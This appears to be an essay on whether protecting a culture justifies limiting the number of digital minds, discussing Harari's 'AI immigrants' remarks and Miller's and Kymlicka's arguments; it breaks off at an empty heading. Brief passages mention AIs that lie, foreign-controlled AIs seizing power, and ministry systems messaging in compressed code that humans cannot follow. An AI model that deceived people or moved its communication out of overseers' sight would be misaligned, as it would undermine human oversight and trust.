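# Cultural preservation as a ground for limiting the number of digital minds

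## Digital minds as newcomers: the analogy and what would be limited

Some political philosophers hold that a community may restrict immigration to protect its culture, language and way of life. The same reasoning might extend to digital minds, which are computer-based systems that have morally important interests, or that people seriously think might have them. If many such systems lived and worked among humans, they could change what people read, believe and talk about, and humans might claim a right to limit their number for that reason. The comparison with immigration reached a wide audience in January 2026, when the historian Yuval Noah Harari spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.

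Harari said that every country would soon face an identity crisis and an immigration crisis. The immigrants would be millions of AIs that can write love poems and lie better than humans and that need no visas, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He acknowledged that they would bring benefits, such as AI doctors, AI teachers and AI border guards to stop human migrants. But people commonly complain that human immigrants take jobs, change the local culture and may be politically disloyal. Harari was "not sure that's true of all human immigrants" but said it would "definitely" be true of AI immigrants. He said they would "completely change the culture of every country", and the captions to the World Economic Forum's recording, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), show that he listed art, religion and romance. He asked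 how parents who dislike an immigrant boyfriend would react to an AI one. He said the AIs would be loyal to a corporation or government overseas, most probably in China or the United States.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had used the phrase "AI immigrants" before Harari did, earlier the same month, and meant it as good news. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Autorul „Sapiens” spune că inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a crea* that he was talking about robots that would do work people no longer want, for example in manufacturing. The comparison can evidently be used to welcome AI as well as to warn about it, and it settles little until somebody explains what the newcomers would do and why that would matter.

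Harari partly explained his claim about culture by pointing to language. Laws, books and scriptures consist of words. If thinking means putting words in order, he said, AI already thinks better than many people, and so AI will take over anything made of words. Until now, he argued, every verbal thought in a person's head began in some human mind, but soon most will begin in a machine. His main example was Judaism, which gives authority to texts, because an AI can hold more of those texts in memory than any human scholar could read. The argument depends on equating thinking with putting words in order, and Harari himself left non-verbal feeling out of it. A good deal of any culture, such as its food, dances and manners, is not made of words either, so his reasoning does not support the word "completely".

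Harari did not explain why a changed culture would be a worse one, what entitles a country to resist the change, or whether half as many AIs would change it half as much. When Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, asked what boundaries he would like to see, he talked about the fading power of words and proposed none. He pressed the leaders in the room on legal standing rather than numbers, asking whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property, bring lawsuits and speak freely. He also flatly denied that AIs are persons in the ordinary sense, saying that they have no body or mind and that there is "zero evidence" that they feel anything. A human immigrant's life goes better or worse depending on whether a country admits them. On Harari's own account, AIs have no such life, so his version of the analogy leaves out the immigrants' interests,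 which are what make immigration a hard moral question.

Harari's three complaints also call for different remedies. A state might answer lost jobs with income support. The complaint about doubtful loyalty concerns who controls the systems and whether they can seize power. Harari illustrated it with the half-legendary Vortigern, a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots and then lost the country to the mercenaries. The argument for cultural limits starts from the complaint about culture, which would remain even if the AIs took nobody's job and obeyed every local law.

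### What counts as a digital mind

Writers define digital minds differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad's survey of expert forecasts, includes any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses observable traits: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, open-ended interaction with an environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system need not show all five. A companion program with a stable personality but no subjective experience could therefore meet Shiller's definition but not the survey's. For an argument about culture, it makes sense to include possible digital minds as well as any certain ones, because people respond to a system's character and cannot inspect whatever experience it may have.

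Whether any existing system has morally weighty interests is unsettled. Shiller calls digital minds "for now, largely hypothetical", and thinks current systems could have moral standing only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) leans the other way and finds it reasonable to take seriously the idea that some AI systems already have wellbeing.

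Part of the disagreement is about whether digital minds could be conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) explains that biological naturalists regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon and doubt that a computer could have it, while computational functionalists think that what it runs on makes no difference. Different theories also imply different tests, and it is unclear whether any of them is legitimate for AI. People also disagree about whether moral standing requires consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent writers who think it possible without consciousness, for instance in a system with sufficiently complex preferences and goals. Mistakes in either direction would be harmful. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth accepts the danger of overlooking real consciousness in AI but worries more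 about false attributions, which could hamper efforts to control AI and divert resources to protecting things that have no welfare.

The argument for cultural limits has two versions, one about beings with moral claims of their own and one about influential machines that have none. Limits on mere machines are far easier to defend. If a system has no interests, a cap does it no wrong, and only humans have standing to object, namely the firms that sell it and the people who enjoy its company or use it in their work. The policy then resembles a quota on imported films. Systems with interests might change the culture just as much, but anyone who defends a cap on them must weigh the value of the culture against the interests of those kept out. While it remains uncertain whether the systems have interests, a legislature could adopt a rule for machines that turns out to bind beings with moral claims.

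### Three kinds of limit

A limit on numbers could apply to how many digital minds exist, how fast people add them, or how many become members of a society. These limits would work quite differently.

A cap on existence might be a law that licenses no more than a million digital companions to run at any one time. Such a law would not limit how often they are replaced. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that whoever deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, and that economic pressure could make such replacement very frequent. A fixed cap might well increase that pressure, since each new mind would have to take an old one's place. If digital minds have an interest in going on living, such a cap would be cruel. It might also do little to preserve a culture, because the population's character could change every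 year while its size stayed the same.

Shulman and Bostrom give an example of a limit on the rate of growth. Suppose humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict how fast people could reproduce, perhaps by issuing reproductive permits under a quota or requiring prospective parents to post a bond covering the child's needs. If those rules would be acceptable for humans in that situation, comparable rules may be acceptable for digital minds that can reproduce as quickly. A yearly quota of permits would slow growth without capping the total population. But Shulman and Bostrom's reason for the restriction is that unrestricted reproduction would bankrupt any welfare system. That is a budgetary argument, so the cultural argument for limits still needs separate support.

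Membership is a matter of legal and political standing. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems were classed as objects wherever the law had ruled on the matter. That may soon change. On 7 June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a new legal category for non-human companies, which could own property, hire staff, sue people and donate to political campaigns without any human shareholder. Harari (2026), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, a column for an Italian weekly, treated the announcement as the step he had warned of in Davos. A country could limit membership by refusing to register such companies, without removing any AI systems.

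Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as corporations, and can decline to create more of them. Natural persons exist whatever the law does, and the law only recognises them. A state that declines to invent a new type of company withholds a convenience. But if some digital minds turned out to be natural persons, a state that shut them out would be denying a fact about them, and the wish to protect a culture would not obviously excuse that.

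*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with the copies. Yet restricting membership may do little for a culture, because an AI system can write a country's songs without having a vote. Harari complained that bots had operated on social media as functional persons for at least a decade, and they did so without any legal standing.

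Any of these limits also requires deciding what to count. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. He would count the friends, because he is interested in the roles that digital minds occupy in people's lives, and by that count he thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s. Counting models or machines would give a very different number. Shulman and Bostrom raise another question that immigration officials have never faced, which is whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice.

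### Admission and creation

An immigrant exists before she asks to enter, with a home, plans and perhaps a family, and a refusal leaves her worse off than she hoped to be. Most digital minds would exist only because people already in the society created them. If a state forbids creating a digital mind, that mind never exists to complain, so the complaint belongs to the people who wanted to create it or use its services. Once a digital mind exists, it may have a complaint of its own, and switching it off could be more serious than turning away an immigrant, who at least has somewhere to go back to.

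The timing of a limit therefore matters. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the "person-affecting" principle in ethics, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this principle, nobody has a duty to create digital minds, however good their lives would be, and if creating them would harm existing people, there is a duty not to. Few accept the principle in its strict form, which would imply, for example, that the present generation has no moral reason to spare future generations the effects of climate change. On many other views, a good life that never begins is a loss, even though nobody suffers it, so a permanent ban on digital minds could be an enormous loss. These disagreements concern only minds that do not yet exist. Once digital minds exist, anyone who defends limits has to justify the limits to them.

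By then some of the usual grounds for favouring one's own may also have shifted. States commonly give more to people who are integrated into the community than to strangers abroad. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a principle would include digital minds who had become administrators, advisers or personal assistants, and that people may have closer ties to these minds than to human strangers in distant countries.

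The contrast with immigration is incomplete. The AIs in Harari's speech belong to foreign companies and governments and reach other countries over a network, so many of them would exist before they arrived. A country that blocked them would be refusing admission in nearly the ordinary sense, although the system would normally keep running elsewhere. For minds made at home, the closer human parallel is birth, which makes it harder to borrow the case for border control. Many people who see nothing wrong with a cap on visas would be appalled by a cap on births. Shulman and Bostrom concede that restrictions on the reproduction of digital minds would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans, but they defend the restrictions on the ground that digital minds could copy themselves far faster than humans can reproduce.

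### The argument in premises

Without the particulars, the cultural argument runs as follows.

1. A culture has value for its members.
2. The arrival of many digital minds would change that culture.
3. The members of a culture may control changes of this kind.
4. Therefore they may limit the number of digital minds.

Few people would deny the first premise, but it does not specify whose culture is in question. A small people with its own language has something definite that newcomers might alter. Humanity as a whole has thousands of cultures and perhaps none that everyone shares, so it is doubtful whether a worldwide cap on digital minds would have a culture to protect. Digital minds that have lived in a society for a while might also count among the members for whom its culture has value.

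The second premise is a prediction, and the disputes about it concern the word "many". A single system that talks with everybody might change a culture more than a million that talk with nobody, in which case a cap on numbers would limit the wrong thing. Speed may also matter, because a society might absorb a population over a century that would overwhelm it if it arrived within five years.

The moral case depends mostly on the third premise. The political philosopher David Miller defends a version of it for human immigration, arguing that citizens may control how their nation's public culture develops. Will Kymlicka supports borders on cultural grounds, but only under certain conditions. Their opponents deny that anyone has a right to keep a culture from changing. Another objection is that fear of demographic replacement has often been a pretext for persecution. This history may discredit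 the principle itself or only the people who abused it.

Someone could also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion. A society might control cultural change through schooling, public money for human artists, or rules about which systems may befriend children, and a right to steer a culture by those means does not automatically include a right to decide how many minds there will be. The inference is easiest to justify when the systems are machines without interests, since a cap then wrongs none of them. It is much harder to justify when they are beings with claims and a gentler measure would have protected the culture equally well.

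## Miller's argument that citizens may control how their culture changes

David Miller, of Nuffield College, Oxford, argues that citizens may control how their culture changes, though he first concedes a good deal to his opponents. As a liberal nationalist, he thinks that liberal and democratic institutions depend on a shared national identity and that the state may therefore sustain one. In *Immigration: The Case for Limits* (2005), he tried to show that a state can treat every member, native or immigrant, as a full and equal citizen and still limit how many immigrants arrive and how fast. Most politicians enforce strict controls without explaining why, partly, he thought, because it is hard to argue for limits without insulting the immigrants who already live in the country.

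Miller was writing about human migrants, so anyone who wants to use his argument for digital minds has to check each step again.

### Why nobody has a general right to move

Miller begins by denying that people have a general right to live in whatever country they choose. Defenders of free migration often treat it like the freedom to choose a job or a spouse. Miller replies that being free to buy an Aston Martin tomorrow would also be good for him, but nobody has a duty to make that possible. He thinks a freedom becomes a right only when it protects a vital interest, meaning something people need whatever they want to do with their lives. Freedom of movement does protect such interests, since someone confined to a small space may be unable to find work, practise a religion or meet a partner. But freedom to move around one decent country is normally enough. People can demand an adequate range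 of options, but not necessarily the option they like best. An aspiring opera singer whose country has plenty of music but no opera therefore has no right to move to a country that has it.

Miller thinks two other arguments for free migration fail for similar reasons. The right to leave a country requires only that some other country is willing to take the person in, just as the right to marry does not guarantee anyone a spouse. Global justice requires rich states to help everyone reach a decent minimum, which they can often do by improving conditions where people already live, but it does not require equal opportunities across the world. Here Miller follows the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who held that distributive justice presupposes a bounded group whose members share goods first among themselves.

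Miller makes an exception for people whose own country cannot or will not protect their basic rights. They may move somewhere safe, though not necessarily to the country they prefer. He admits that any state can at some point say it has done enough, so a genuine refugee may find no state willing to take her.

Much of this would apply to digital minds that already run abroad. A system running securely on a server in Oregon has no obvious vital interest in serving customers in Portugal. But if its operator planned to delete it, it would resemble a refugee, and a state with spare computing capacity might owe it shelter. On Miller's view, other states could also meet that duty by persuading the United States to forbid the deletion.

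### From cultural change to cultural control

Miller thinks that states need good reasons to turn people away, whereas a tennis club can stop at 100 members without giving any. What states withhold matters far more than tennis, he argues, and the people they reject cannot start a country of their own. He offers two reasons for turning people away, one about culture and one about population.

Miller's first point concerns what he calls the public culture, the shared values, symbols and language that partly make up a nation's political identity. He assumes that such a culture supports democracy and other social goals, which he has argued elsewhere. Immigrants arrive with values that differ from it to some degree, and they both absorb part of it and change it. For instance, an established church will matter less to a country's national identity once the country has become religiously mixed.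 Miller accepts that immigration will usually change a public culture rather than destroy it, and that public cultures change anyway, as when church attendance might have been falling before any immigrants arrived.

Miller acknowledges that his case looks weak at this point, because if a workable public culture survives, it is not obvious why anyone should mind which one it is. A state could then justify limiting only the speed of immigration, so that newcomers have time to absorb the culture. He replies that people have an interest in controlling how their culture changes, because they want to shape how their nation develops and to see themselves as carrying on a tradition. He calls this cultural continuity and distinguishes it from rigidity. He thinks the most valuable cultures adapt to new circumstances, including the subcultures that immigrants bring, so he does not hold strong preservationism,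 the view that a culture should stay as it is now.

Having an interest in something does not by itself give a person authority over it. Parents have an interest in whom their children marry, for example, but no right to veto the marriage. To show that citizens may control how their culture changes, Miller relies on his earlier argument that outsiders have no right to enter. On that view, the citizens' interest in cultural continuity has to outweigh only the outsiders' interest in entering. It might justify very little if outsiders did have a right to enter.

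Miller's main example is language. In many countries people have good economic reasons to learn English, and the national language could wither within two or three generations, leaving its literature readable only in translation. Governments respond by requiring the language in schools and the media and by restricting foreign-language imports. If many immigrants then arrive who do not speak the national language, they will probably choose English as their second language, which gives natives who deal with them another reason to use English. Miller concludes that the state may limit immigration, or at least favour applicants who already speak the national language, as Quebec does.

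Digital minds could weaken a language in the same way if people had to use English to deal with them. But a digital mind need not have a single native language. If Iceland required every system operating there to speak good Icelandic, a large number of them might give Icelanders more chances to use the language than they have now. Miller's milder alternative, favouring newcomers who speak the language, would then be enough to protect it, and the example would support a language requirement but not a cap.

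Miller also gives the example of the built landscape. People feel at home in a place partly because its churches, public buildings, villages and fields bear the marks of earlier generations whose values they recognise. A replacement culture might hold the society together equally well but have no connection with the place. The physical part of this example hardly applies to digital minds, since they do not need houses or churches, and planning law can deal with data centres. But people may also feel at home among songs, jokes and newspapers because people like them made those things, and that feeling could fade if digital minds made most of them.

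Miller's other reason for limits is population. Crowding makes it harder to find open country, travel without congestion and protect wildlife, and he thinks citizens may decide whether to restrict their numbers, live less wastefully or put up with the consequences. Digital minds would use electricity and land but would not fill the roads. Miller also points out that a state has little incentive to restrain its population growth if it can export the surplus. This applies surprisingly well to digital minds, since a country whose firms sold them abroad would be in that position.

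Miller also says that it is in everyone's interest for fast-growing countries to adopt birth control policies. He therefore accepts measures that reduce how many people come into existence when the aim is to limit population, but not when the aim is to preserve a culture. In a later essay, *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, he grants that controlling reproduction to keep a nation's values stable seems incompatible with liberal democracy. Anyone who wants to restrict the creation of digital minds for cultural reasons therefore needs a premise that Miller does not supply, namely that making a digital mind is more like admitting a stranger than like having a child.

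Miller sums up the citizens' interest in control by saying that, without the right to exclude, nations could not be what Walzer called "communities of character", meaning lasting associations whose members have a special commitment to one another and "some special sense of their common life". This claim seems too strong, since Scotland and Wales have kept their own characters for centuries without any power to keep out the English. Heavier immigration might have changed that, but then a people would need the power to exclude only in some circumstances. Walzer's definition also leaves open whether digital minds could be members of such a community. If they could form commitments to the people around them, they might come to belong to one.

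### What a state owes to those it refuses

Miller holds that a state owes an explanation to the migrants it turns away, because they have a substantial interest in entering. The explanation must refer to something of real significance to the society they hoped to join. A country that admitted only red-haired women, for example, would insult everyone else. In Miller's view, a state may never select by race or sex, and it may select by religion only where a religion is still an essential part of the public culture, as in his example of Israel.

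This condition matters for digital minds that already exist elsewhere. Refusing them merely because they run on silicon would be close to selecting by hair colour. The state would have to cite something that affects the society, such as how fast they multiply or a foreign company's control over their opinions. A digital mind that nobody could copy, and that had formed its own opinions, could fairly complain about a ban based on those reasons. If nobody has made the minds yet, the state owes its explanation to the people who want to make or use them.

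In 2005 Miller also thought that a state may favor applicants whose cultural values are close to those of its own population. He said this follows directly from cultural self-determination, and he ranked cultural closeness ahead of useful skills. In a later note to his essay on self-determination, he takes no stand on whether states may ever select by culture, but he still thinks the overall rate of admission may depend on how different the newcomers' values are likely to be. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Why Immigration Policy Should Be Culture-Sensitive* rejects cultural selection as arbitrary discrimination, since an applicant may be eager to escape the culture she grew up in. It prefers slowing immigration overall or spending more on integration.

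Miller may have written that essay himself. The Center's website has a profile of him (*David Miller*), and the essay has much in common with his other work, but neither fact proves that he wrote it. Either he gave up a conclusion he had once thought followed directly from his main argument, or someone who shares many of his premises declined to draw it.

The objection to cultural selection has less force against a rule for digital minds. Nationality is poor evidence of what an individual immigrant believes, but copies of one system may well share a character that their maker chose and can document. A regulator who judged them by their origin would therefore make fewer mistakes. The regulator would also need a cap less, because a country could accept any number of systems whose character suited it. The danger is that a government would use this power to fill the country with minds that agreed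 with the government.

### Three ways to understand the appeal to culture

In *David Miller on Immigration Policy and Nationality* (2007), the political philosopher Sune Lægaard distinguishes three reasons Miller might have for thinking a shared public culture important: it is socially useful, it gives people a context in which to choose how to live, or a people is entitled to determine it. He concludes that Miller's nationalist arguments are either implausible or peculiarly weak compared with other reasons for restricting immigration, and that several of them would be better without the appeal to nationality. In *Liberal Nationalism on Immigration* (2009), he argues that adding nationality to ordinary liberal principles makes no practical difference to the reasons for restricting immigration or the criteria for choosing among applicants.

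Suppose first that a culture matters because it is socially useful. Its value then lies in fostering the trust and solidarity that make people willing to pay taxes that help strangers or obey rules that nobody enforces. Lægaard's suggestion that the argument doesn't need nationality is very plausible here. Anything that produces trust would serve the purpose, and a state could restrict immigration to protect trust whether or not its culture remained recognisably Danish or Portuguese. Radoilska (2014), in *Immigration, Interpersonal Trust, and National Culture*, asks whether people in a democratic welfare state need a shared national identity to trust one another, and social scientists disagree about the evidence. Miller's best reply is that nobody can invent a unifying culture from scratch, because it has to connect with the history and landscape of the place. That is a practical reason to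 build on the existing culture, but a society could do so and still let it change a great deal.

The appeal to usefulness applies to digital minds that join in the cooperation trust supports, for example as officials or business partners. It also applies to machines without interests, since people might lose the habit of trusting each other if they dealt mostly with machines. But it could favour admitting digital minds. The Center for Growth and Opportunity essay counts flags, poets, legislatures and lakes among the reference points that hold a society together, and its author explains that people can share these without agreeing on why they matter. A system trained on a country's books and newspapers could recognise all of them on its first day, which few immigrants can do. If a society also needs its members to make sacrifices for one another, advocates of limits have to show that digital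 minds would be unwilling or unable to make them.

A culture is a context of choice to the extent that it provides ways of living and gives them a point. For example, nobody can choose to become a court poet in a country with no court and no interest in poetry. The philosopher Joseph Carens, better known for opposing immigration controls, takes this consideration seriously. In a passage quoted on the blog Open Borders, he argues that an adequate idea of freedom must include the background conditions that let people pursue their most important goals, even when those conditions are a by-product of many separate decisions.

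Miller's opera singer example raises a problem for this version of his argument. If outsiders can demand only an adequate range of options, it is hard to see why insiders should be able to demand more, and immigration normally leaves the insiders' range adequate or widens it. Miller himself notes that people widely regard multicultural societies as culturally rich. He could answer that citizens need only a legitimate interest in keeping their options, because outsiders have no right that this interest would have to override. He could add that sometimes the range itself is in danger, since nobody can live their life in a language that everyone around them has stopped using.

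Digital minds might add options faster than immigrants ever have, for example by giving every village a teacher of every instrument. But they could also destroy options that depend on other people taking part. Someone who wants to be a novelist in a society that reads human novelists loses that option if readers switch to novels by digital minds. The appeal to a context of choice is therefore strongest for activities that need human participants, and it gives no reason to limit digital minds that don't affect those activities. If digital minds came to form their own plans within a culture, the culture would be their context of choice too, and they would share the interest in keeping it going.

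The idea that a people may determine its own culture is closest to what Miller wrote in 2005, and he has since developed it. He imagines that somebody offers to reprogram you painlessly overnight, so that you wake up with new beliefs and values and at least as many choices as before. He thinks most people would refuse, because they value the self-determination of the people they now are. People can change their aims completely and remain self-determining, as long as they do so for reasons they have come to recognise for themselves. A group needs continuity too, along with broad agreement about who belongs to it, a way of making decisions that members can identify with, and some consensus about where it is heading.

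Immigration disturbs this continuity even when immigrants remain a minority. Their claims of justice redirect public policy, for instance towards some form of multiculturalism. Once they are citizens, they can also change the result of a close vote. Miller mentions a referendum on Quebec's independence that the separatists lost by 54,288 votes.

Miller credits Lægaard with raising an objection to this in 2013. The young also replace the old and often reject their values, yet liberal democrats do not propose to restrict births or take away young people's votes. Allard (2017), in *The Great Wall of Britain*, makes a similar objection, citing the rapid secularisation of Europe in the twentieth century, and adds that Miller never explains which immigrant values would threaten which decisions. Miller first answers that a society facing one threat to continuity need not ignore another. He also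 points out that children absorb much of a society's outlook from parents, friends and schools, while immigrants' adaptation depends on how quickly they arrive and how well the state integrates them. This second answer is reasonable, but it supports limiting the rate of immigration more clearly than limiting the total.

Some digital minds would resemble the children in this argument, and others would resemble the immigrants. If a university in Tallinn trained a system on Estonian archives to work with Estonians, it would be odd to exclude it for lacking an Estonian upbringing. A system that gives millions of people opinions chosen by a foreign company is much closer to the overnight reprogramming Miller describes. In that case, the threat to self-determination comes from the company's control over the system's values.

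It is also unclear who should decide. In an interview, spiked's *The strangers in our midst* (2018), Miller said that a larger community and a smaller one inside it would both have rights of self-determination. Britain and Scotland, for example, could then take different views of digital minds. Humanity as a whole does not obviously meet his conditions for self-determination, since it has no agreed direction and no common way of making decisions. A worldwide cap would therefore need some other justification.

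### How much depends on the facts about immigration

Miller's 2016 book on immigration, *Strangers in Our Midst*, draws heavily on social science, but the philosopher Alex Sager thinks much of this evidence is bad. In *Book Review*, Sager says Miller repeated a debunked newspaper story about Eastern Europeans poaching the Queen's swans and wrongly described most irregular migrants as having entered illegally, when most of those in Britain had overstayed their visas. He also accuses Miller of assuming without good evidence that immigrants push down wages, presenting a hypothetical model by the economist Paul Collier as a study, and overstating research that links diversity with distrust. Allard doubts the research on trust too, because it comes from the United States and largely reflects relations between black and white Americans.

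Sager argues that if the burdens of immigration are mostly illusory, the case for restricting it is much weaker. He also complains that Miller neglects racism as an obstacle to integration and treats natives' prejudices as inevitable, although politicians and journalists help to create them.

Miller could withdraw most of the disputed claims and keep his central argument. In the essay on self-determination, he says that recognising the effects of immigration implies "no judgement about whether they are desirable or undesirable". The effects need only be significant for citizens to be entitled to decide what to do about them. *Immigrant Neighbors, Workers, and Caregivers in Our Midst*, a discussion of his book in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that he also denies that a philosopher could lay down one correct immigration policy for every liberal democracy.

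This reply weakens Miller's position in another way. The interest in controlling a harmless change is presumably weaker than the interest in preventing a harmful one, and he has to weigh it against the interests of the people the state excludes. The political philosopher Sarah Fine has questioned whether self-determination is valuable enough to outweigh theirs. Miller says this challenge is hard to answer in a short space and leaves it open. He also believes that a state owes reasons to the people it refuses, and a reason that depends on a false story about swans is a poor one to give them.

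There is even less evidence about digital minds, because no country has lived with a large population of beings it recognised as such. Claims about lost trust or failed integration are therefore forecasts. Advocates of limits might do better to rely on citizens' interest in controlling how their culture changes. That could be enough to justify keeping out machines that have no interests, but if the systems' own lives can go well or badly, advocates have to answer Fine's objection.

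Sager also objects that closing borders endangers migrants. More than 3,000 migrants drowned in the Mediterranean between January and August 2016, and he blames this largely on Europe's closure of legal routes for claiming asylum. This objection applies less well to digital minds, because a state could block a foreign system from its networks without putting anyone in physical danger.

### Equal citizenship and the timing of a limit

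Miller argues that a state's right to exclude immigrants comes with a duty of equality. Democratic states are communities of equals, in his view, so they must give all long-term immigrants full citizenship and help them take part in political life. He rejects any permanent class of non-citizens, whether guest workers, illegal immigrants or asylum seekers waiting for a decision. He allows refugees to have temporary status, but only until it becomes clear that they cannot realistically go home.

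If Miller's principle protects digital minds, it forbids states from letting them work in large numbers without political rights, a compromise that many governments might find attractive. A state unwilling to make them citizens would have to refrain from creating them. The problem is worse because digital minds are easy to copy, and the state might owe every copy a vote. Miller's egalitarianism therefore strengthens the case for limiting creation, since a country that could not absorb so many new voters, and could not justly deny them the vote, could protect its self-determination only by not creating them.

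The state has fewer options once a digital mind has settled in its society. The philosopher Javier Hidalgo argued that if self-determination can justify keeping people out, it can also justify expelling unwanted citizens. He imagined Leticia, a poor American who also holds Mexican citizenship. She costs the state more than she pays in tax, and her values differ from those of most Americans. Miller agrees that deporting her would be wrong, because she has rights that applicants lack. He holds that anyone who has made a life in a place has a right to stay there, since people need a secure place for their relationships and projects. Citizens have a further right because they have accepted the burdens of citizenship. A resident keeps the right to stay even if she would lose little by moving. Miller compares her to the owner of a wood who values it only as an investment but may still keep out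 a neighbour who loves it.

A digital mind with friends, work and plans in a country would seem to have the same protection as Leticia. If Miller's argument rules out deporting her, it must also rule out deleting settled digital minds to protect a culture, since deletion is graver than deportation.

Some limits can apply to digital minds that already exist. Miller distinguishes between residents and outsiders, and a mind running in another country is an outsider. On his view, a state may refuse it entry unless it is in the position of a refugee. A mind made within the country is a resident from the start, so any limit on such minds has to apply before they exist. A state may also stop adding digital minds after it has made some, just as countries with many immigrants restrict further immigration. The digital minds who had become citizens would then have a vote on the restriction.

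A firm might try to avoid the duty of equality by making minds for a fixed term. Miller's allowance for temporary refugees would not help the firm, because a refugee can return home when the danger has passed, but such a mind would have nowhere to go.

The duties that Miller expects of immigrants are also hard to apply to digital minds. According to Allard, Miller's book gives immigrants the same rights as natives and, in exchange, lets the state require them to learn its language and political culture and pass a citizenship test. Radoilska discusses a similar proposal of his, which treats immigration as a quasi-contract between immigrants and the receiving society. A digital mind might pass the test immediately without caring about the country. A mind created inside the country never chose to come, so the state could hardly say that the mind had accepted the terms by arriving.

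Some digital minds may need a status other than equal citizenship. Miller is concerned with people who can become active citizens. A system that could suffer but could not form a political opinion would need protection but have no use for a vote. Young children are citizens without votes, but they grow up to form political opinions, which this system might never be able to do. Miller's account of equal citizenship does not establish what a state would owe such a being.

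The duty of equality is hardest to apply when somebody breaks the rules. Suppose a country licenses a million digital minds and a company secretly makes ten million. Miller holds that a state may not leave even illegal immigrants without citizenship indefinitely. The same would apply to the extra nine million minds, and there would be no country to send them back to. If the state made them all citizens, other companies would learn that they could defeat the cap by ignoring it. So the state would have to stop companies from exceeding the cap in the first place, perhaps by inspecting data centres and imposing penalties large enough to deter them. Its inspectors would also need to know which systems had morally weighty interests, or the country might find out only years later that it had acquired a class of non-citizens.

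## Kymlicka's conditional defence of borders and his rules for animal newcomers

Will Kymlicka, a political philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, defends borders for the sake of individual freedom. He starts with one person working out how to live, whereas Miller asks what citizens may control together. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka describes culture as a person's context of choice, because she learns what each of her society's options is worth through its language and history. He calls a culture that provides this context a societal culture. Edward Laws explains in *Democracy, Self-Determination and Political Membership* (2010) that Kymlicka means a common language and social institutions in a particular territory. People can share a societal culture while disagreeing about religion, family life and almost everything else.

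A societal culture can therefore change a great deal and survive. Quebec was largely Catholic and conservative until the 1960s, when it quickly became much more secular. On Kymlicka's view, the Québécois kept their societal culture because they still had a full set of institutions that worked in French. A young woman in Montreal in 1975 had different options from her mother's, but she could still make sense of them. Unlike Miller, Kymlicka does not let citizens object to a change merely because they did not steer it.

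Kymlicka defends borders as a way to protect a nation's culture as a whole. He thinks most people would give up the freedom to settle in any country they liked if this made their own nation's survival more certain. In his view, open borders would make it more likely that settlers from other cultures would overrun the nation, and he finds the preference for borders reasonable. Kymlicka's *Territorial Boundaries* (2001) adds that if a great many people with very different cultures arrived, a liberal state might be unable to integrate them by democratic means, whatever their political values.

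Laws replies that a rich and stable state can protect its language and institutions through measures such as language classes, and that closing the border as well would be "culturally protectionist overkill". He thinks Kymlicka's reasoning supports at most a limit on the pace of immigration, though he accepts that the case of a small and vulnerable national minority may be different.

A large population of digital minds need not endanger a societal culture in Kymlicka's sense. If they spoke Danish and worked in Danish schools, courts and newspapers, Denmark would still have its language and institutions, even if its films changed a great deal. The danger would be greater if digital minds ran the institutions in a way that people could not follow. Suppose the systems in a ministry negotiated with each other in a compressed code, exchanging thousands of messages an hour, and issued a daily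 summary in Danish. A young Dane who wanted to be a civil servant would lose that option, even though every law was still published in her language. Kymlicka's argument could justify a rule that keeps such work in a human language and at a human pace. It would justify a cap on numbers only if such rules failed.

### Immigrants and national minorities

Kymlicka applies different rules to different minorities, depending on how each group became a minority. *Comparative Perspectives* (Kymlicka 2017) describes three approaches that Canada uses: multicultural citizenship for immigrant communities, bilingual federalism for Quebec, and self-government and treaties for Indigenous peoples. The Québécois and the Indigenous nations already had societies of their own when a larger state absorbed them, often by force, so they may keep their own institutions. Most immigrants chose to leave one society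 for another, and Kymlicka expects them to integrate into the new one.

He also expects the society to change for immigrants. In *Multicultural Citizenship*, a short paper with the same title as the book, Kymlicka (2012) says that the state must in return remove barriers such as language, consult the groups that its decisions affect, reasonably accommodate different holidays and dress, and run public institutions that reflect the whole population. For example, an immigrant who learns French in Montreal can fairly ask that her children's school mention people like her.

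A digital mind would not fit well as either a national minority or an immigrant. It has no homeland that a larger state conquered, so it lacks a national minority's usual claim to govern itself. But if a firm in the country made it, it did not choose to come, and Kymlicka expects immigrants to integrate largely because they chose to come. Perhaps it is still fair to expect a digital mind to integrate, because a mind that learned everything it knows from human writing has no other societal culture to give up and would lose less than most immigrants do. The state would still have to remove pointless barriers. For instance, a bank that demanded a fingerprint from every customer would shut out even digital minds that could manage an account.

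### The fair-share condition

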